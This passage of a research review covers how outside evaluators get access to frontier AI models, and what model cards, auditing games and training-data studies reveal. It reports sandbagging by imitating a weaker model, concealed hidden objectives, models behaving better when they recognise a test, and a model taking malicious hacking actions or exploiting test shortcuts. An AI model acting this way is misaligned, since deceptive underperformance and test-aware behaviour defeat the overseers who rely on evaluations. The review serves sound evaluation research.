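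Cryptographic proofs would have limits even if they took little computing power to produce. A proof can establish that a model scored 3% on a hacking test, but not that the test was well designed. A proof that a model was trained on a particular dataset does not show whether the company has trained another model. Someone also has to decide in advance what to prove, whereas an evaluator reading a transcript may notice something that nobody thought to ask about. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to compare proofs with enclaves, repeated calculations and physical sensors. Cryptographic proofs for large commercial models are still a subject of research, and auditors cannot yet order them.

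### Released weights

A developer can also publish the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then read the activations, fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and repeat someone else's experiment on the same version. Researchers don't need personal connections to get the model, and no company can withdraw it during a study. This is the only form of white-box access that researchers without an agreement can count on, which is why most of what they know about white-box testing comes from open-weight models.

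The developer gives up nearly all control in return. A licence may forbid misuse, but the developer cannot see what users do or recall the file if the model proves more dangerous than expected. Some of the people who remove a model's refusals are criminals. WormGPT, a chatbot sold for phishing and writing malware, was built on an openly available model called GPT-J, according to Hurel and colleagues. The security objection is therefore strongest here, and it grows with the model's capabilities. The benefit to research will usually outweigh the risk for a weak model. But publishing a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon would expose everyone to a danger that a few evaluators could have studied under supervision.

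Releasing a model to only a few hundred people is still unsafe, because any one of them can leak it, as happened with LLaMA. Software that resists modification might help, but Shevlane judged that models on users' own machines would always be harder to control than models in the cloud.

Publishing a model's weights also discloses less than it seems to, because the weights contain no readable record of the training data, the developer's own test results or the incidents its staff have seen.

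## Does deeper access change what researchers find?

Giving outsiders deeper access to a model costs a developer money and increases its security risks, so it matters how much more those outsiders would find. Researchers can measure this by planting a secret in an open-weight model, such as a hidden goal or a habit of failing on purpose, and seeing which tools uncover it. They can check the results because they know what they planted, whereas nobody knows the right answer for a new commercial model. The results so far support some kinds of deeper access much more strongly than others.

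### The argument against black-box audits

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading models mostly consisted of sending in text and reading the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choice of questions shapes the result. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. When a request fails, testers can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. They also can't rely on the model's explanation of an answer, which may have little to do with how the model reached it.

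Casper and colleagues' most important point is that deeper access can help show that a problem is absent. One transcript can prove that a model misbehaves, but no number of good transcripts can prove that it never will. They give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box tester can only compare answers and look for pandering. A tester who can read the activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user seems conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be pandering to them. A badly built classifier would also fail, so the tester first has to show that the classifier can detect something the model does represent.

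Gradients let a program calculate which changes to a prompt would make a failure more likely, while a black-box tester has to guess. Fine-tuning can revive abilities that safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results. These materials help an auditor choose tests and trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

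The paper surveyed existing techniques and did not compare auditors who had different access. Some of its best evidence on gradients came from image recognition, where a program can make slight changes to a pixel that it can't make to a word. By its own account, some black-box methods are competitive on language models. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on a model of any design, carry less risk than deeper access and record how the system really behaves. Both papers support using black-box tests, but they leave open how much auditors gain from deeper access, and for which problems.

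### Looking for rare behaviour

Black-box testing can miss very rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 100,000 attempts. If *p* is that probability, the chance of seeing the answer at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3 ÷ *p*, or about 300,000 attempts. A tester who stops after 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing the answer. Yet if customers make the request a million times a day, the model will give the dangerous answer to about ten of them.

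The tester also has to recognise the harmful answer, which would turn up about three times in 300,000 attempts. A screening program that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would mix those three with about 300 false alarms.

Testers can avoid all this sampling by using log-probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for more accurate estimates. Suppose the tokens of a five-token answer have probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is their product, exactly 1 in 100,000. In practice, the tester adds the logarithms, which come to about −11.5, and converts the sum back to a probability. This takes a single pass through the model, provided the developer's interface returns log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies.

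Because the result covers only one exact wording, it is a minimum for the behaviour as a whole and can badly understate the danger. If a million wordings each had a probability of 1 in 100 billion, the model would give one of them once in 100,000 attempts, but a tester who checked a single wording would think the danger negligible. The problem is worse for long answers, because a particular 500-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ even if the model gives every token a 90% probability.

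Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning. The tester has to go back to sampling and average over many chains of thought. The shortcut works best for multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter, and worst for agents that take hundreds of steps.

### Fine-tuning and suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of the 2024 argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge and leave everything else intact. They saved versions at different stages and added one model that others had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five searched for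 effective prompts, and six altered the model's activations or weights.

The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompting method raised the score to only 28%, so a black-box tester would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best method that altered the model raised the score to 66%.

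Fine-tuning was especially effective. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 models. The British AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompting method that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning runs used no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and a model is unlikely to learn that much biology in one step, though it could have learned a little because some of the examples came from biology papers.

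Che and colleagues also tested whether altering a model helps predict how it will respond to untried prompts, and found a smaller gain. When they used only the results of other prompting methods to predict the worst result from prompting, their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with what happened. Adding results from altered models raised the correlation to 0.83, so the predictions explained about 69% of the variation instead of 59%.

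This evidence comes from one small model and its variants, and the researchers knew the model had once had the knowledge. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a fine-tuning result is also better evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights than of what a customer could do with a prompt. Still, the jump from 28% to 66% is the clearest measured benefit of any kind of deeper access. Casper and colleagues classed fine-tuning as white-box access, but under the later taxonomy a developer can offer it as grey-box access.

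### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different access looked for the objective and three found it. This shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it did not measure false alarms.

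The British institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether auditors could detect "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. An evaluator whose model has just failed fifty hacking attempts worries about this possibility. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify the ones that were sandbagging. The red team trained two models to do badly on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password, which let the referee confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

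In the first phase, the blue team had the models' weights and 160 person-hours but could not train the models or use gradients. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for patterns in the activations, in this case patterns associated with deception. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers per test. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was underperforming:

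| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

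Cedar fooled the team because its wrong answers imitated those of a weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and answered 8 without it. The weaker model answered 6. Both wrong answers came with ordinary-looking, careless reasoning, so the transcript showed no sign that Cedar could do better. Neither prompting, nor training it to stop refusing, nor training it on tests where it was already doing its best reliably restored its performance.

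The probes did better, picking up signs of deception across many tests, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Several other ways of examining the internals looked promising after the game, but the researchers already knew the answers when they tried them.

Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored both underperforming models to their full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that had not been holding back, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. The team also ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test, the only test where it was underperforming, and wrongly became less suspicious of it. Later analysis suggested that this training would have revealed Oak's underperformance.

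The false alarms matter less to an evaluator who mainly needs to know what a model can do. The evaluator can fine-tune the model on one correct solution, run the hacking test again and report the higher score, without determining why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do much the same until detection improves.

The rules somewhat favoured deeper access. The red team could train its models to defeat black-box methods but not detectors that read activations. Taylor and colleagues chose this rule to represent a developer that keeps such detectors out of training, but a dishonest developer might train against them. They also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that learned to underperform by itself. The main game had only one blue team and two guilty models, too few to give reliable error rates.

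### When black-box tools did better

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the shortage of human auditors by using an AI agent built on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of a larger Llama model. One copy flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests, and another gave only praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, at two different strengths, which made 56 models in total. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

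With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best sets of tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They gave the agent more control than a chat window does over the text the model was continuing. For example, the agent could choose how a reply began or have the model write the user's side of the conversation. A second AI model supplied a wide variety of inputs. A developer can allow all this without revealing any internals, but an evaluator can't do it with only the public chat product.

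Tools that read or changed the models' activations produced mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against disclosing it, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was nearly four points lower with the tools than with chat alone. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models began reporting faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

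Some tools helped with individual models. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 tries. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, it succeeded eight times because the concepts pointed it towards AI policy. However, with each of two black-box tools it succeeded 15 times. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

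This result does not necessarily contradict the British game, where black-box methods failed badly, because the two experiments tested for different things. A model usually reveals a hidden tendency once the tester finds the right topic, but a model that hides an ability by copying a weaker one may leave no sign in its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not let their agent use fine-tuning, the method that worked best in the British game. Their results are therefore a reason to doubt current tools for reading activations, but provide little evidence about other forms of deeper access.

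### Models that recognise a test

None of these experiments involved a model that behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for deeper access mainly because models might do this, and it cites experiments on commercial models.

In one study, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Someone who could only read the reasoning would know that o3 had mentioned a test but not whether this had changed its behaviour. To find that out, the researchers had to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

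Editing works only when the model states its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's staff looked for unstated suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that translates activations into text. They found it in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in 0.8%. When they suppressed the activation patterns linked to recognising a test, in both that model and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outsiders with black-box access could not have run either experiment, because both require access to the model's activations.

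Apollo Research wants developers to give evaluators whatever access their own testers used, unless the developers can show that the access is unnecessary or that something else works as well. This would include a version of the model in which the developer has already suppressed those patterns.

These experiments support the claim that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, and that researchers need more than its output to measure the effect. They don't establish how accurate the measurements are. Nobody has an independent record of when Mythos Preview recognised a test, so the number of false alarms among the 6.5% is unknown. Suppressing activations may also disturb a model in other ways, as the false admissions in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment suggest. A tester could check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns to the same degree and seeing whether misbehaviour rises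 just as much. Apollo Research and AVERI, which wrote the proposal, would benefit from the access it recommends.

### Access is not evidence

The main objection is that an evaluator may get all the access they ask for and still learn nothing reliable, because the tools don't work or nobody can repeat the test. The title of a Brookings paper, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, sums up this objection. The think tank published it in September 2026, after leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and it asks how to make the results useful.

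Tools for reading a model's internals are especially open to this criticism. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran the standard analysis, which found brain activity apparently related to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to similar results in AI. Several popular methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against a serious alternative and state how uncertain it is.

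Specialists have also lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific practical problems.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers outside verification valuable but worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to treat a safety evaluation like any other experiment and consider what it measured and which claims that measurement supports.

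The experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues supports this objection. Control over the raw text did not help the agent at first, and its success rate stayed at about 35%. The rate passed 50% only when a second model supplied varied inputs. The agent had the same access to the target model in both cases but used it better in the second. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler tools, the agent never used it.

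Although all this is a good reason not to treat access as proof of safety, it is a weak argument for withholding access. Researchers can't learn whether a probe works on the largest models by trying it only on small ones. The objection also applies to black-box tests, which misled the blue team more than the probes did. The objection does suggest that evaluators should say what access they had, as Casper and colleagues asked in 2024, and report how often their tools find planted behaviours and how often they raise false alarms.

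### Measured benefits and untested arguments

The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, which revealed abilities that prompting missed in two separate experiments, though both used Llama models and one tested only two underperforming models. One large experiment supports giving evaluators control over the raw text. Editing a commercial model's reasoning changed its measured behaviour, and the benefit of log-probabilities follows from arithmetic, within the limits described above. Evaluators can use all of these without seeing activations or holding the weights, so a developer that refuses white-box access for security reasons can still offer the best-supported kinds of access.

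The case for letting evaluators read and change activations is weaker today but could become stronger. Current tools help with some models but mislead with others. The case depends mainly on the possibility that models will recognise a test without mentioning it, and the best evidence of that comes from a developer studying its own models. No experiment described here compared outside evaluators with and without this access to a commercial model.

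The case for access to documents, incident records and staff also rests on argument and individual cases, such as METR's finding that OpenAI's incident reports were more informative than its own tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally. Such claims involve a whole company, so planted-secret experiments can't easily test them.

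## What do model cards and system cards tell researchers, and how are they used?

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer rely mainly on the documents it publishes when it releases a model. These began as one- or two-page forms and can now run to hundreds of pages.

### The original model card

In the 2010s, companies sold software for recognising faces and sorting text with little information about where it failed. The public often learned of failures from the people affected. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems could not detect her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers test for such failures themselves and publish the results alongside the model.

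"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections. The first gives details such as the model's maker, version and licence, and the second lists the uses the developer intended and those to avoid. The third covers the groups of people, equipment and conditions that might affect performance. The remaining sections cover the metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

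The results were the most important part of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report them separately for each group, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a face detector finds 95% of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 60% of 100 darker-skinned ones. Its overall score is still 91.5%. They also asked for results for combinations of groups, such as Black women, and cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to show why. The company had hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for the factory, but the judges reasoned that it could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people.

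The paper names seven kinds of reader, from engineers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. None is a researcher checking whether the developer is telling the truth. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) also raises the concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, did not expect developers to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also accepted that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". Developers who leave out this information today are still following the original proposal.

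### What 32,000 model cards contained

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, encourages developers to attach a card to each model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% of them (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a keyword search to find which sections each developer had filled in.

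| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers readily explained how they had built a model but were much less likely to explain where it failed. When they did report test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test, which Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to prevent. Software appears to have written 85% of the environmental sections.

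Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card affects a model's downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes per card. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately relative to the others. So a card probably helps people choose a model, although a download doesn't show that anyone read the section on limitations.

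### From model cards to system cards

A model card works best for a model with a single use. A general chatbot has many uses, and its behaviour depends on the model and on the filters, instructions and tools around it. Developers therefore began to publish system cards, which cover the whole product.

OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, is the best-known early example. It described the model's dangers in more detail than OpenAI had for earlier models, including what had gone wrong when people tried to misuse it and what OpenAI had done about it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an online compilation, quotes OpenAI's statement that it began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022, about seven months before release. But OpenAI disclosed less about how it had made GPT-4 than it had for earlier models. In the accompanying technical report,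 it declined to give the model's size, architecture, training data or training method, citing competition and safety.

The same is true of much longer cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, but *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, listed the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

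### What two recent cards disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a model that the company considers capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws by itself. The card answers many of the questions an outside researcher would ask.

| Question | What OpenAI published | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| How did the tests work? | Purpose, format and scoring of each main test, often with the score that would cause concern | The questions and data for private tests |
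| How large were they? | For example, 322 virology questions, 869 hacking challenges and 54,218 simulated coding tasks | Full transcripts, beyond a few examples |
| How hard did testers try? | For an attack on a browser, the highest effort setting, up to 64 helper agents and 29 hours | For many other tests, more than a general statement that staff tried various methods |
| Which version did they test? | Whether outside testers had a near-final, helpful-only or safeguarded version | The versions themselves |
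| Were safeguards on? | Off for jailbreak tests (attempts to talk the model out of its refusals), on for tests of how it treats under-18s | The means to repeat the tests with safeguards off |
| What did OpenAI withhold? | A statement that it left out product names, configurations and attack methods | The details, at least until the flaws are fixed |

Reasoning effort matters because a model often scores higher when it can think for longer. In its card for the previous generation, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had already begun to plot scores at several effort levels instead of giving a single figure.

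A patient reader can also find evidence that complicates OpenAI's summary. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one of its tests Astra never attacked a forbidden target, while Sol did so 55.4% of the time. Results from UK AISI appear much further on. It put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it still took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo Research found little misbehaviour in its tests, but considered this weak evidence because it had little time and Astra often mentioned that it was being tested.

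OpenAI also reports mistakes that nobody could have found from the scores. One test asked the model to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, and the model was not supposed to know that only one would. Staff who read the transcripts saw that some earlier checkpoints had worked this out from a setting with "single_true" in its name. In a hacking test on which Astra scored 100%, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different flaw from 2024 that it remembered. OpenAI concluded that the score might be inflated and built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

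Anthropic's cards cover one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can use Mythos. Readers need to check which name a result belongs to, because a low score for Fable on a biology test may reflect its safeguards more than the model's knowledge.

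The November card for these models describes a trial in which people used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scientific problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on the virus problem, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

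Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. OpenAI's card gives such numbers for most of its biology tests, though OpenAI calls them indicative and several of the tests are very different from real weapons work. Anthropic's trial looks more like real research, but readers can't tell what result would have led the company to decide otherwise.

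### One score, counted four ways

One result in the Astra card shows how much an outsider can learn from a published figure. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, which people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, a threshold based on experts' answers, as a sign of high risk. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals count as correct.

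With 60 questions, those percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. Astra therefore got 38 right and 6 wrong, and the result depends on how one counts the other 16, which it refused or only partly answered. If OpenAI ran the test several times, these numbers are averages.

| Treatment of the 16 questions | Score | Compared with the 80% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60, or 63.3% | Below |
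| Assume random guesses, a quarter of them right | 42 of 60, or 70.0% | Below |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44, or 86.4% | Above |
| Count them as right | 54 of 60, or 90.0% | Above |

OpenAI uses the last method because it wants a cautious upper limit. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out. Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach 80%. It would have got about 14 right if it knew those answers as well as the others, but the refused questions may have been harder. The sample is also so small that, even if the refusals were random, the 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 44 runs from about 73% to 94%, which includes 80%.

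The best way to settle the matter would be to put the same questions to a helpful-only model. OpenAI reports helpful-only results for several tests of more extreme biological risk, but it adjusted the score for this one instead. A researcher would need the questions and answers, the same version of Astra, the prompt, the effort setting and the tool that classified answers as refusals to reproduce the published figures. The transcripts of the 16 unanswered questions might be enough to challenge them.

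SecureBio could make this kind of check on a different test because it wrote the questions. On its 322 virology questions, OpenAI reported a score of 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. Excluding refusals gives about 60%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version on what appears to be the same set and got 57.8%. With 322 questions, chance alone could explain a gap that small.

OpenAI treats Astra as a high biological risk in any case, so a recount of the 60 questions would not change its safeguards. Its conclusion that Astra falls short of the next level, "Critical", matters much more. That level covers helping an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI based the conclusion on four tests, three of which use unpublished laboratory data. In one, Astra had to predict which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells. It scored 0.42 and a helpful-only model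 scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75 that OpenAI set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. Outsiders can question the threshold, but they can't check Astra's score without the data. OpenAI could let them check it in an enclave or a supervised room without publishing the data.

### Why developers leave things out

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI withheld the products' names and the attack methods because the products might still be vulnerable. This is a good reason to withhold them, but only until the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates. Developers, like evaluators, also have good reason to keep test questions out of future training data.

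The risk of helping attackers and the wish to protect commercial secrets don't explain everything the cards leave out. No attacker would benefit from knowing how many times OpenAI ran a test, how wide the margin of error was or how many experts set the baseline. OpenAI's section on data and training describes Astra's data in one sentence. Commercial secrecy explains why companies say so little about a model's size and training, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out the details of a safety test.

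Time and effort are probably also part of the explanation. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, in part because some figures were labelled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores from a test it had set up wrongly. To their credit, both companies published a list of the changes, but researchers who quote a card should record the date of their copy.

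### Standards, scores and missing cards

Several groups have tried to define what a good report should contain. In 2025 researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Under STREAM, developers should explain what a test measures and which result would worry them, and describe the model version tested, the effort made to draw out its abilities, the number of runs, the margin of error and the performance of human experts. OpenAI's account of the 60 questions meets much of this standard, including the threshold, its basis in expert answers and the effect of refusals, but the written description has no margin of error or number of runs.

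The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed their criteria and added companies, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable. In 2025, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. The index found that developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after models are released.

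Developers sometimes publish a model's card after releasing the model, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

More often, a card exists but doesn't cover the version that a researcher cares about. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 left out the Pro version, which uses more computing power on each question. OpenAI (2026) treated the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computing power could matter. This is a sensible way to save effort, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists separate cards and addenda. The document for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the Astra card, so anyone studying Terra has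 to read both and work out which of the older results still apply.

### What researchers do with the documents

Nobody appears to have published an interview study or survey on how safety researchers use system cards, or a count of how often they cite or reuse them. Liang and colleagues measured downloads, which mostly reflect people choosing a model to use. The remaining evidence is published work that draws on the documents, which leaves out anyone who read a card and found nothing useful.

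Much of that work treats company documents as data. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how a company will handle severe risks, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion. Unlike system cards, which report on particular models, frameworks are commitments about future conduct, and Stelling and colleagues warn that what a company does may not match what it has committed to in writing.

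The compilation of testing timelines uses system cards more directly, to show how long outside evaluators had with each model. The reported durations can differ by source. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the system card lists 15 days for METR's work, while METR's own report lists three weeks. Both may be right if the system card counts only working days. The compilation includes only models whose developers or evaluators disclosed a duration. An AI model did most of the research, with human spot checks. Charnock and colleagues relied on similar information to interpret the EU's code of practice, so what companies choose to publish can influence how others interpret their legal duties.

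Scores from different cards may also not be comparable, which makes it harder to track progress over time. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. Between the cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, it also changed the scoring of one hacking test, which raised scores slightly, and improved the grading of another. A chart that takes each model's score from its own card could therefore show gains that come partly from changes in scoring.

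Other readers use cards to dispute a company's decisions. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion on biology but rejected a separate one about autonomy. He answered the company's reasoning in the card with an outside estimate from METR, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He also compares companies' cards. His review of an earlier OpenAI card, *GPT 5.5*, calls it "stingy" beside the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. Readers can dispute a threshold decision only if the company has published it, though one commentator's reviews don't show that researchers in general use cards this way.

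Examples of researchers using a card to design their own test of a model are harder to find, though the cards contain material that would help. OpenAI's account of the remembered flaw, for instance, gives anyone testing Astra's hacking skills good reason to use only recent flaws. Apollo Research used Anthropic's published experiments on Mythos Preview to argue for deeper access. That is a step towards testing, but the developer must still consent. Researchers often cannot repeat a published test through an ordinary account. OpenAI, for example, ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the additional safeguards in the public product, so a customer who sends the same prompts is testing a different system.

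## What do researchers learn about training data?

Even the longest system cards contain little information about a model's training data. Developers first train a model to predict text from web pages, books and code (pre-training), then use example conversations and graded tasks to shape how it behaves (post-training). Researchers who could search all this data could answer questions that they can't settle by testing the model.

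### What the data would settle

Test questions that have leaked into the training data can distort experiments as well as scores. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 maths problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. This made it seem that training with random rewards had improved the model's mathematical ability.

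Mingqi Wu and colleagues then showed the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they reported that it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a similar Llama model. It did so for none of the problems published after Qwen2.5 came out. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The random rewards had probably helped the model recall answers, though Shao's team had suggested that they strengthened a useful habit of reasoning in computer code. Alibaba had published the model's weights but not its training data, so Wu's team had to infer from the model's behaviour what they could have checked directly by searching the data.

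Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous in a safety test than it really is. A model that remembers the answers to a biology test looks more dangerous, while one that has read about an honesty test may behave well only in that test.

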